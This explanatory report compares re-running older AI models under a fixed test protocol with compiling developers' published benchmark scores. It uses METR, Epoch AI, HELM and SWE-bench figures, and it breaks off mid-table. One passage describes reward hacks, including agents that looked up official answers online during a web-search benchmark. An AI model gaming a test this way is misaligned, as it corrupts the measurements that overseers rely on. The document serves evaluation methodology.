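# Re-running older AI models under one test setup versus using developers' published scores

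## What are the two ways to build a series of scores?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for measuring what an AI model can do. The tasks might be answering multiple-choice biology questions, fixing bugs in a program, or breaking into a practice network. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. People who worry about AI risk care most about benchmarks that test dangerous capabilities: attacking computer systems, helping someone build a biological weapon, or carrying out long projects without human supervision.

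A single score gives the level of a capability at one date. Forecasting that capability also requires its rate of change, which takes scores for several generations of models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) argues that good safeguards depend on benchmarks that can track and forecast specific capabilities, because many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards by measuring those capabilities. Most of the researchers behind the paper work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own.

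An evaluator can get scores for older models in two ways. The first is to test the models again under one current setup, which yields re-run scores. The second is to collect published developer scores, the figures that each developer reported in a release post, a paper or a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release). Re-running takes money and access to the old models. Collecting published scores is cheap, but the scores being compared may come from quite different tests with the same name.

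### A score belongs to a model and a protocol

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the protocol, though people quote scores as if they depended on the model alone. The protocol is everything fixed about a test apart from the model: tasks, prompts, software, limits, number of attempts and scoring.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs it and scores the result. If the model has to take actions as well as answer, the harness includes a scaffold, which turns the model into an agent by giving it tools, prompts and a loop. In the loop, the model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write while attempting one task. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budget and settings to get a model to show what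 it can do. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may have elicited it badly, and the score alone doesn't show which.

How much the protocol matters depends on the kind of test. In a small experiment described in its newsletter, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran one open model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It varied the prompts and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test this small. The setup mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, an agentic test of repairing faults in real software projects. Switching the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. This is a problem for tracking dangerous capabilities, because realistic tests of hacking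 and autonomous work are also agentic.

A starker case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules players must work out as they play. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the runs are unusually well documented. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages instead of dropping them.

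OpenAI had an incentive to prefer the higher number, but ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, found an even wider gap when it ran OpenAI's next flagship itself. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting scores 62.7% through a minimal interface common to all providers, and 98.6% on the same games through one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. (The best score through OpenAI's features was 99.9%, at a slightly lower reasoning setting.) ARC Prize calls each set-up a "harness", though they differ in the scaffold.

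### How each procedure works

To build a series by re-running the models, the evaluator chooses tasks, fixes a protocol, runs every model through it, and plots each score against the model's release date, not the test date.

Choosing tasks is hard because those that challenge a new model are often far too difficult for an old one. Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare 13 models released between 2019 and 2025, but GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. So they added 66 very short tasks, such as picking which of four files most likely holds a password, to a collection whose longest tasks take a skilled person about 30 hours. They could then compute each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time.

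Fixing the protocol means writing down many small decisions. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI uses Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK government. On GPQA Diamond, it gives every model an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task), the provider's default randomness setting and a request to reason step by step, and it runs most models 16 times. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize records a reasoning level and token limits for each model and uses a single run. Either choice is acceptable, but a series has to use the same one throughout. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains that it runs older models as well as recent ones to study broad trends.

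Even then, "the same protocol" usually means the same protocol with a few fixes. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, set out to give every model identical prompts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard format for Claude 2. Claude 3 accepted it but replied in full sentences where the scoring software expected one letter, so Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with only a letter. Whether such fixes make a test fairer or less uniform is partly a matter of taste, but Mai and Liang did publish their prompts.

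To build a series from published scores, the compiler picks a benchmark that developers have reported over several generations, finds each model's score, records its source and test conditions, and plots the results. The conditions are the hard part to record. Epoch AI, which also collects outside results and gives a source for each data point, warns that whoever ran the benchmark often left out the prompt and the randomness setting. Sometimes even the set of tasks differs. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

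A compiler also needs a rule for models with more than one score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists the inputs to a combined index of AI capability, takes the highest score across settings. The index uses developer-reported scores on 14 benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Taking the highest score makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, but it favors models that happened to be tested in more ways.

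Test conditions are easily lost when published scores are compared, as happened when Google launched Gemini. Mai and Liang describe a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU with a score for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from an elaborate method in which the model reasons before it answers, while GPT-4's came from the ordinary method of showing the model five worked examples. With the ordinary method, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%, below the 86.4% reported for GPT-4, so the choice of method determined which model scored higher.

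No settled standard makes published scores comparable by default. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A July 2026 guide from an international network of evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agentic evaluations because of extra complications such as scaffold design.

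Developers' figures can still be accurate. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that most of them agree closely with its own runs. But subtracting one figure from another can be misleading.

### A worked example

This invented example has two models, released a year apart, and two protocols, one from each year. The later protocol has a better scaffold and a larger token budget.

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
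|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 60% |

Each developer tested its model with the methods of its day. The published scores are 30% for the older model and 60% for the newer one, so a series compiled from them shows a gain of 30 points. An evaluator who runs both models finds a gain of 15 points under the new protocol and 20 points under the old one.

Switching to the new model under the old protocol adds 20 points, which is the model effect. Switching to the new protocol with the old model adds 15, which is the protocol effect. If the two effects simply added up, the new model would score 65% under the new protocol, but it scores 60%. The 5-point difference is the interaction, which makes the total gain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 points. It arises because the new protocol adds 15 points to the old model's score but only 10 to the new model's, perhaps because the new model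 already does some of what the scaffold provides. The like-for-like gain between models therefore depends on the protocol, and it is correct to report either 20 points under the old protocol or 15 under the new one.

The difference is large for a forecast. Suppose a capability becomes alarming at a score of 90%, and scores rise in a straight line (a crude assumption, since they have a ceiling). The compiled series rises 30 points a year and reaches 90% one year after the new model. A series that uses one protocol throughout takes two years, rising from 60% at 15 points a year under the new protocol or from 50% at 20 points a year under the old one.

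The 30 points may reflect a real gain, because someone who wants to misuse a model in the second year has both the new model and the new scaffold. But the compiled figure measures that combined gain only if each developer reported the best result anyone could get at the time, and nothing guarantees that they did. The compiled series can also understate progress if the later developer used a stricter protocol than the earlier one.

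The launch of GPT-6 Astra provided real figures for three of the four cells in the same table. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW describes how news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points. Sol's figure came from the minimal interface, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like gain is 55 points, which is still very large. TNW acknowledges that its own launch story made the mismatched comparison. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column. Calculating the interaction would require the missing fourth figure, Sol's score on the same games with OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used because it comes from the public games, while the other figures come from a set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private.

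### Where the problem first became plain

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) found large gaps when they collected published scores for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They picked 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. Even after they pooled results from earlier papers, the average model had scores on only 17.9% of the scenarios. The original papers on two major models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. The scores that did exist often came from different methods. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some developers had trained their model further for the task and others had only prompted it.

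So Liang and colleagues themselves ran 30 models from 12 organisations, using the same scenarios and style of prompt. This took 4,939 runs and raised coverage to 96.0%. They conceded that a model that does badly with their prompts might do well with others.

HELM dealt mainly with missing scores. A year later Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, found that existing scores were not always comparable. Its public leaderboard showed much lower MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models than Meta's paper did. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff tested the same models with three implementations of MMLU: the original code, Stanford's HELM, and the harness that the leaderboard used, which came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

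| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The questions were identical, but the prompts differed by a few words, and the rules for determining the model's answer differed more. The original code compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so a model lost the point if its most likely output was some other word. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the whole answers, letter and text together.

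Moving from EleutherAI's version to the original raises LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points and lowers GPT-NeoX-20B's by 7, almost to the 25% expected from guessing. It also reverses the order of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B. This interaction is much larger than the one in the invented example, and it means that adding a fixed number of points can't convert one set of scores into the other. Hugging Face adopted a revised version of EleutherAI's code that matched the original and began re-running all the models.

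## How are older models re-run, and what does it cost?

Re-running an older model takes nearly as much work as testing a new one. Multiple-choice questions take little work, but agentic tasks take so much that when METR last changed its tasks and software, it re-ran fewer than half of the models it had already measured.

### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its latest estimates, describes the work from start to finish. METR's staff first connect to the model and find out how it behaves. If the developer hasn't released it yet, they also set up access controls and debug any new features of its interface. For an open model, which any company can host, they need a host that runs it correctly and retains no data, because METR keeps most of its tasks secret.

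The model behind a name can change, so an evaluator who re-runs it a year later has to check that it is still the same model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ran nine models on nine agentic benchmarks, found that some providers swap the model behind an address without notice. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could by default serve differently compressed copies of a model under one name.

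The next step is elicitation, in which the staff try the model on a small set of development tasks, separate from the tasks used for the final score. They choose a scaffold and make small changes to remove failures caused by the setup rather than the model. Tuning the scaffold on the test itself would inflate the score of whichever model it was tuned for.

In the main test, METR then runs every task six times independently, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. It repeats the tasks because a model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

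METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs. This probably excludes the 66 very short tasks in the current suite of 228, since six runs on each of the other 162 tasks makes 972, while six on every task would make 1,368. The runs would take a day if nothing went wrong, but the software breaks or a task needs repair, and staff have to restart some of them.

METR then checks for reward hacks, which are runs where the model got the score without doing the task. For example, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one web-search benchmark where an agent had looked up the official answer online. METR's staff flag suspicious runs, as do language models and keyword searches. Several people review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

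The last step turns passes and failures into a time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, the formula gives an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one, so the model's 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

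METR's software searches for the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the estimate. It fits each model separately, so re-running one model doesn't change the others' estimates, but changing the human time for a task can change the estimate for every model that attempted it.

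The whole procedure usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

### METR may change the scaffold from model to model

METR gives every model the same tasks but not always the same scaffold. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) lists the scaffold used for each model. Most models used a basic one called modular-public. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 got more elaborate scaffolds because they seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback.

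METR now does most of its measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a basic loop of action and result. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software then carries out the best-rated one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 used ReAct and GPT-5 used Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggest that each model does better with the scaffold it used in those tests than with the other one.

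METR compared both scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models, and found no statistically significant difference in time horizons. It recomputed the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. This is decent evidence that METR's plain scaffolds weren't lowering these models' results, but the comparison covers only two models, and METR thinks its adapted versions of the commercial tools could do moderately better with more work.

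Even for this small comparison, METR had to add retries for requests that timed out, read through the runs where the commercial tools did much worse, and re-score some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

METR's protocol therefore equalises the effort spent eliciting each model's capabilities more than the software used to test it. An evaluator has to judge which scaffold suits a model and when it has had enough help, and another evaluator could judge differently.

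### Epoch AI keeps its settings fixed

Epoch AI leaves much less to judgement in the benchmarks it runs itself. It doesn't adapt its prompts or settings for particular models. It runs most models through the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 16 times, which produces 3,168 answers per model. It does eight runs on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. It then plots the average of the runs, with error bars of one standard error on either side.

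It also publishes its task definitions and, for most of these benchmarks, every answer the models gave, including those from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Readers who doubt an old model's score can therefore read the answers used to calculate it.

Fixed settings can understate what weaker models know. Yi-34B-Chat, an open model from China, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often got the answer format wrong and Epoch AI gives no credit for those answers. METR's development stage is meant to catch this sort of failure, but unlike Epoch AI's approach, it takes staff time for every model.

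### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR changed its protocol and re-tested some of the models it had already evaluated, calling the result Time Horizon 1.1. It published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers can see the effect of re-running the models.

The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. METR was running short of hard tasks, so it more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates.

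METR also moved from Vivaria, the testing software it had built in 2023, to Inspect.

It had estimates for 33 models under the old protocol and made new ones for 14. It gives three reasons for leaving out the rest. Some models were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The remaining models were so far behind the best ones when they came out that new estimates were unlikely to change the trend. Leaving out this last group is a sound way to save money if one only wants the trend at the frontier, but it means fewer new estimates for models behind the frontier.

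The table shows 50% time horizons in minutes for seven models that METR measured under both protocols.

| Model | Old protocol | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

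Under the new protocol, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looks faster. GPT-5's horizon is now 61 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4, up from 26 times under the old protocol.

For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as about 20% more rapid progress, which is roughly the percentage drop in doubling time. The growth rate rose by about 26%, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. At those rates, the time horizon grows by a factor of 4.6 or 6.9 in a year, so the choice of protocol makes a big difference to a forecast two or three years out. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

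The uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap (129 to 211 days under the old protocol, 107 to 161 under the new), and the two trends use slightly different sets of models, so 131 days is not simply a corrected version of 165. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so it is now measuring something slightly different. Running models on common tasks puts them on the same scale, but the trend still depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. Each protocol used a common set of tasks, yet their estimates of the speed of progress differ by a quarter.

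Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. But METR carried over the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the first three points are identical in both calculations and some agreement was built in. (Whether old and new estimates belong on one line at all is a separate question.)

The new suite made the estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the range fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old protocol to 2.3 times under the new one. The new range is still wide, from 170 to 729 minutes.

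### Did the new software change the scores?

METR had changed the tasks and the software at once, so it needed to separate the two. It took the old tasks, ran five models on them in both Vivaria and Inspect, and got these time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

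METR then compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed by the most minutes, rising 34% on Inspect, but METR did not find its scores significantly different. Time horizons evidently vary considerably between runs of the same tasks.

METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's version for some reason led them to perform slightly better. METR looked at the tasks with the biggest differences and found no pattern.

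When METR ran three of the models on the new suite in both systems, the differences nearly disappeared. GPT-4o scored 6 minutes on Vivaria and 5 on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56 and 57, and o3 116 and 119. Moving to Inspect therefore lowered o3's score by 16 minutes on the old tasks but raised it by 3 on the new ones. This is the kind of interaction described in the earlier worked example, although time horizons are so noisy that chance could explain much of it. METR concludes that the new tasks and random variation caused most of the changes in Time Horizon 1.1 and that the new software caused relatively little, and the figures support this.

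METR used Inspect for all but two of the 14 models in Time Horizon 1.1. It ran those two, the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview, through the new tasks on Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew them.

### What the runs cost

Many older models cost very little to re-run on a multiple-choice exam. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates costs by multiplying the number of tokens in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by what providers charged for them at different dates. Among models that, at some point, no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the median cost of one pass through GPQA Diamond was $0.08, or $1.28 for all 16 passes. Larger models that reason at length cost more.

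Agentic tests can cost more to re-run because the model may take hundreds of steps and repeatedly re-read its own history. The most useful cost figures for a dangerous capability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that develops Inspect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, far higher than usual, because recent models can make use of the extra tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, paid from under $1 for an easy challenge to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

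A run costs AISI $10 on average, and AISI points out that the expense comes from running many tasks many times. At that price, METR's 1,000 runs per model would cost $10,000, or $140,000 for 14 models. These figures are only a rough guide to what METR pays, because its tasks are different and its standard token limits were lower in the comparison with Claude Code and Codex, at 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

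For their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. Testing one model cost an average of $13 on a set of data-analysis tasks and over $450 on a set of web-browsing tasks. On the web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their scores were two percentage points apart. Although the project was built to fill gaps in other people's results, Kapoor and colleagues never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on these tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

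*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses later data from the same leaderboard and puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. At that rate, testing ten older models would cost about $8,000. A small research group could afford that once, but perhaps not every time the benchmark changes.

METR's original study used more resources than you would guess from any of these figures. Kwa and colleagues estimate that running the models, including in preliminary experiments, took the equivalent of 50,000 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, or nearly six years on one chip. They also used over 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours. Re-running an older model doesn't require repeating the human attempts, but adding new tasks does require new human attempts, which presumably helps explain why so few of the long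 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured times.

Staff time can matter as much as computing. Before they built shared software, Kapoor and colleagues could spend a person-week setting up one benchmark. Interface changes can also break a working setup. Several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from the interface for o3 and o4-mini. Kapoor and colleagues also had to throw out test results they had already paid for when they discovered that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

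### Are these costs rising?

Running the newest models on benchmarks has quickly become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues studied three benchmarks covering science, mathematics and software repair, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the best-performing model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, while the price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The best models cost more to run despite falling prices because they are bigger and write far more before they answer.

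Counting all models, not only the best, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but a run now costs thousands of dollars for some models. Gundlach and colleagues worry that these costs will shut out academic groups and leave evaluation to private companies that share only some of their findings.

If today's best model costs at least three times as much to run as last year's, older models are the cheaper ones to re-run. Some also drop in price after release. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80%. But Gundlach and colleagues found that prices rose for a few models, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering them. A new protocol with a larger token budget can also make an old model more expensive to test than it was the first time.

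### Why a change of protocol brings a new bill

Suppose an evaluator has tested ten models and then adds tasks. To compare those models with the next release on the full set, the evaluator has to run all ten again, at least on the added tasks. That release therefore requires testing eleven models, instead of the one it would have required if the tasks had stayed the same.

Time Horizon 1.1 had 73 new tasks and 40 with revised definitions, so no model had attempted 113 of its 228 tasks in their current form. METR might have reused its old results for the other 115 if it had not also changed its evaluation software. The software change turned out to make little difference on the new suite, but METR had to run the models to find that out.

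An evaluator that has kept the record of every pass and failure can redo its analysis at almost no cost, because it doesn't need to run any models again. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting without any new runs. A leftover mathematical penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures in the table above predate the correction, so they are somewhat too high for the newest models.

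Evaluators can also save money by assuming some scores instead of running the tests. Kwa and colleagues couldn't use their scaffold with GPT-2, which can take in only a short stretch of text at a time, so they gave it a zero on every task in the two harder sets. This was reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero on the same tasks, and removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on the other results. An evaluator who adds 20-hour tasks could also assume zeros for the weakest old models, but this is riskier for a model like o3, which might complete one or two of them.

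METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged suite is nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete most of it, and that METR will have to design longer tasks. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Models that improve quickly tend to outgrow the tasks used to test them, so an evaluator tracking their progress should expect to pay for re-runs repeatedly.

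### What compiling costs instead

People who compile published scores don't pay for the runs that produced them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* also uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark's public leaderboard had results for 101 agents, with five attempts at each task. The researchers copied the results of these nearly 45,000 attempts from a web page. But they could get only the data on the leaderboard, which didn't break down the cost of each agent's run.

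Compiling published scores requires careful reading to establish each score's model version and test conditions. Gundlach and colleagues describe a mild case of this difficulty, in which they matched Epoch AI's scores to archived pages of prices. Many of the archived pages failed to load. The researchers also left out scores that didn't specify a model version and those whose model names they couldn't match between the two sources. They ended up with prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond but only 19 on SWE-bench Verified.

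Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on their nine benchmarks and nine models. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold. For the other seven, no one could have compiled a like-for-like series from those results, however carefully they read them.

Most large collections combine re-run results with published ones. Epoch AI takes some results from outside partly because running those benchmarks itself would be too expensive. For example, its *METR Time Horizons* page copies METR's estimates directly. That page describes about eight runs per task, mostly on the modular-public scaffold, as in Kwa and colleagues' 2025 work, but METR's current page gives six runs and a choice of scaffolds.

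Anyone compiling scores also needs to notice when a source revises its figures. METR revised its figures in January 2026 and again in March. Its page of current estimates still gives, in an FAQ answer, a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. That estimate comes from the old protocol, and the Time Horizon 1.1 estimate is more than an hour longer.

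## How far do developers' published scores differ from independent runs?

Collecting published scores would save nearly all of this money if they matched independent results. The two usually agree within a few points on multiple-choice tests, but on agentic tests they often differ by about five points and sometimes by more than fifteen. For a growth rate, the size of the gap matters less than whether it changes from one model to the next, because a constant gap cancels out when you subtract one model's score from another's.

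### Multiple-choice tests

Epoch AI made the most direct comparison. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published GPQA Diamond score with its own.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
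| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the published and independent scores by the standard error to check whether the difference was too large to be due to chance. The usual cut-off is about 2, and no model's result exceeded 1. Epoch AI took this as a sign that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

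The test isn't sensitive enough to fully support that conclusion. With standard errors this large, a developer could overstate a score by about 4 points, or 6 for some models, and still pass. Testing the models one at a time also can't detect a small bias that they all share, and there is weak evidence of one. Excluding Mistral, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each published score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, there would be about a 6% chance of at least six of the seven being higher.

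A paired test, which compares the two sets of results question by question, might detect smaller gaps. Epoch AI's standard error seems to reflect mostly which 198 questions happened to be chosen for the benchmark. The developers used the same questions, so this source of error cancels out in the difference between the scores, leaving only the variation between runs.

If Epoch AI ran GPT-5 its usual 16 times, variation between runs adds only about a third of a point of error to its average, compared with about 1.4 points for a single run. This estimate comes from the standard error of 2.2 points on 198 questions, which corresponds to a variance of 0.096 per question. A single right-or-wrong answer at 84.5% accuracy has a variance of 0.131, and averaging the runs would have removed the difference of 0.035. The 1.2-point gap for GPT-5 could therefore easily be chance if OpenAI ran the test once,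 but probably not if OpenAI also averaged 16 runs. Either way, a gap of one point would hardly affect a forecast.

Some of the agreement may also result from how testers choose their setups. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, people who benchmark open models often have to try different hosts and settings until they reproduce a known score. This is a sensible way to catch bugs, but a score tuned to match the developer's is weak evidence that the developer was right. Half the models in the table are open, so this could affect their scores.

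The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a large exception. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI thinks different settings caused the gap but can't say which ones. The eight-model comparison doesn't include this model because it covers only each developer's best. A growth series also needs older models, and the comparison gives little assurance that their published scores match independent runs.

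### Agentic coding tests

In February 2026, the team behind SWE-bench Verified ran current models on it with one simple scaffold. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results, and *SWE-bench Verified* (There's AI For That) collects the developers' own figures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in the independent run and 80.9% in its developer's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% and 80.8%, and MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, scored 75.8% and 80.2%. The developers' scores are 4 to 5 points higher for all three models, so the models look about equally good in either set.

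The gaps aren't always so even. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page of collected results, lists Opus 4.5 at 78.2% with one public scaffold and 77.8% with a simpler one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 76.0% with the first and 68.4% with the second, so Opus's lead grows from about 2 points to about 9 with the simpler scaffold.

Epoch AI's own scores for key models improved significantly when it re-ran them on an upgraded setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade on 12 February 2026, with a new scaffold, environments and token limits. The changelog doesn't give the size of the improvement, and the default graph now shows only results from the new version. Anyone who had combined Epoch AI's January scores with its March ones would have credited the models with gains that came from the setup.

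Epoch AI may still get lower scores than developers do. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, lists GPT-5.1 at 68% on Epoch AI's scaffold and 76.3% in OpenAI's report. These figures are second-hand and need checking, but an 8-point gap would fit the scaffold effects of 11% and 15% that Epoch AI found for other models.

The set of tasks differs too, though this seems to matter less. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fixed the faults and moved to all 500. Removing Epoch AI's 16 problems from another leaderboard's results for GPT-5 mini lowers its score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI's omission could matter somewhat more. A model that solved 75% of the 477 problems would score about 71.5% on the full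 set if it failed the other 23 and 76% if it solved them.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), includes a comparison that isolates the effect of the scaffold. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. CAIS ran every model with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line. It also ran several OpenAI models with Codex, including the three in this table.

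| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
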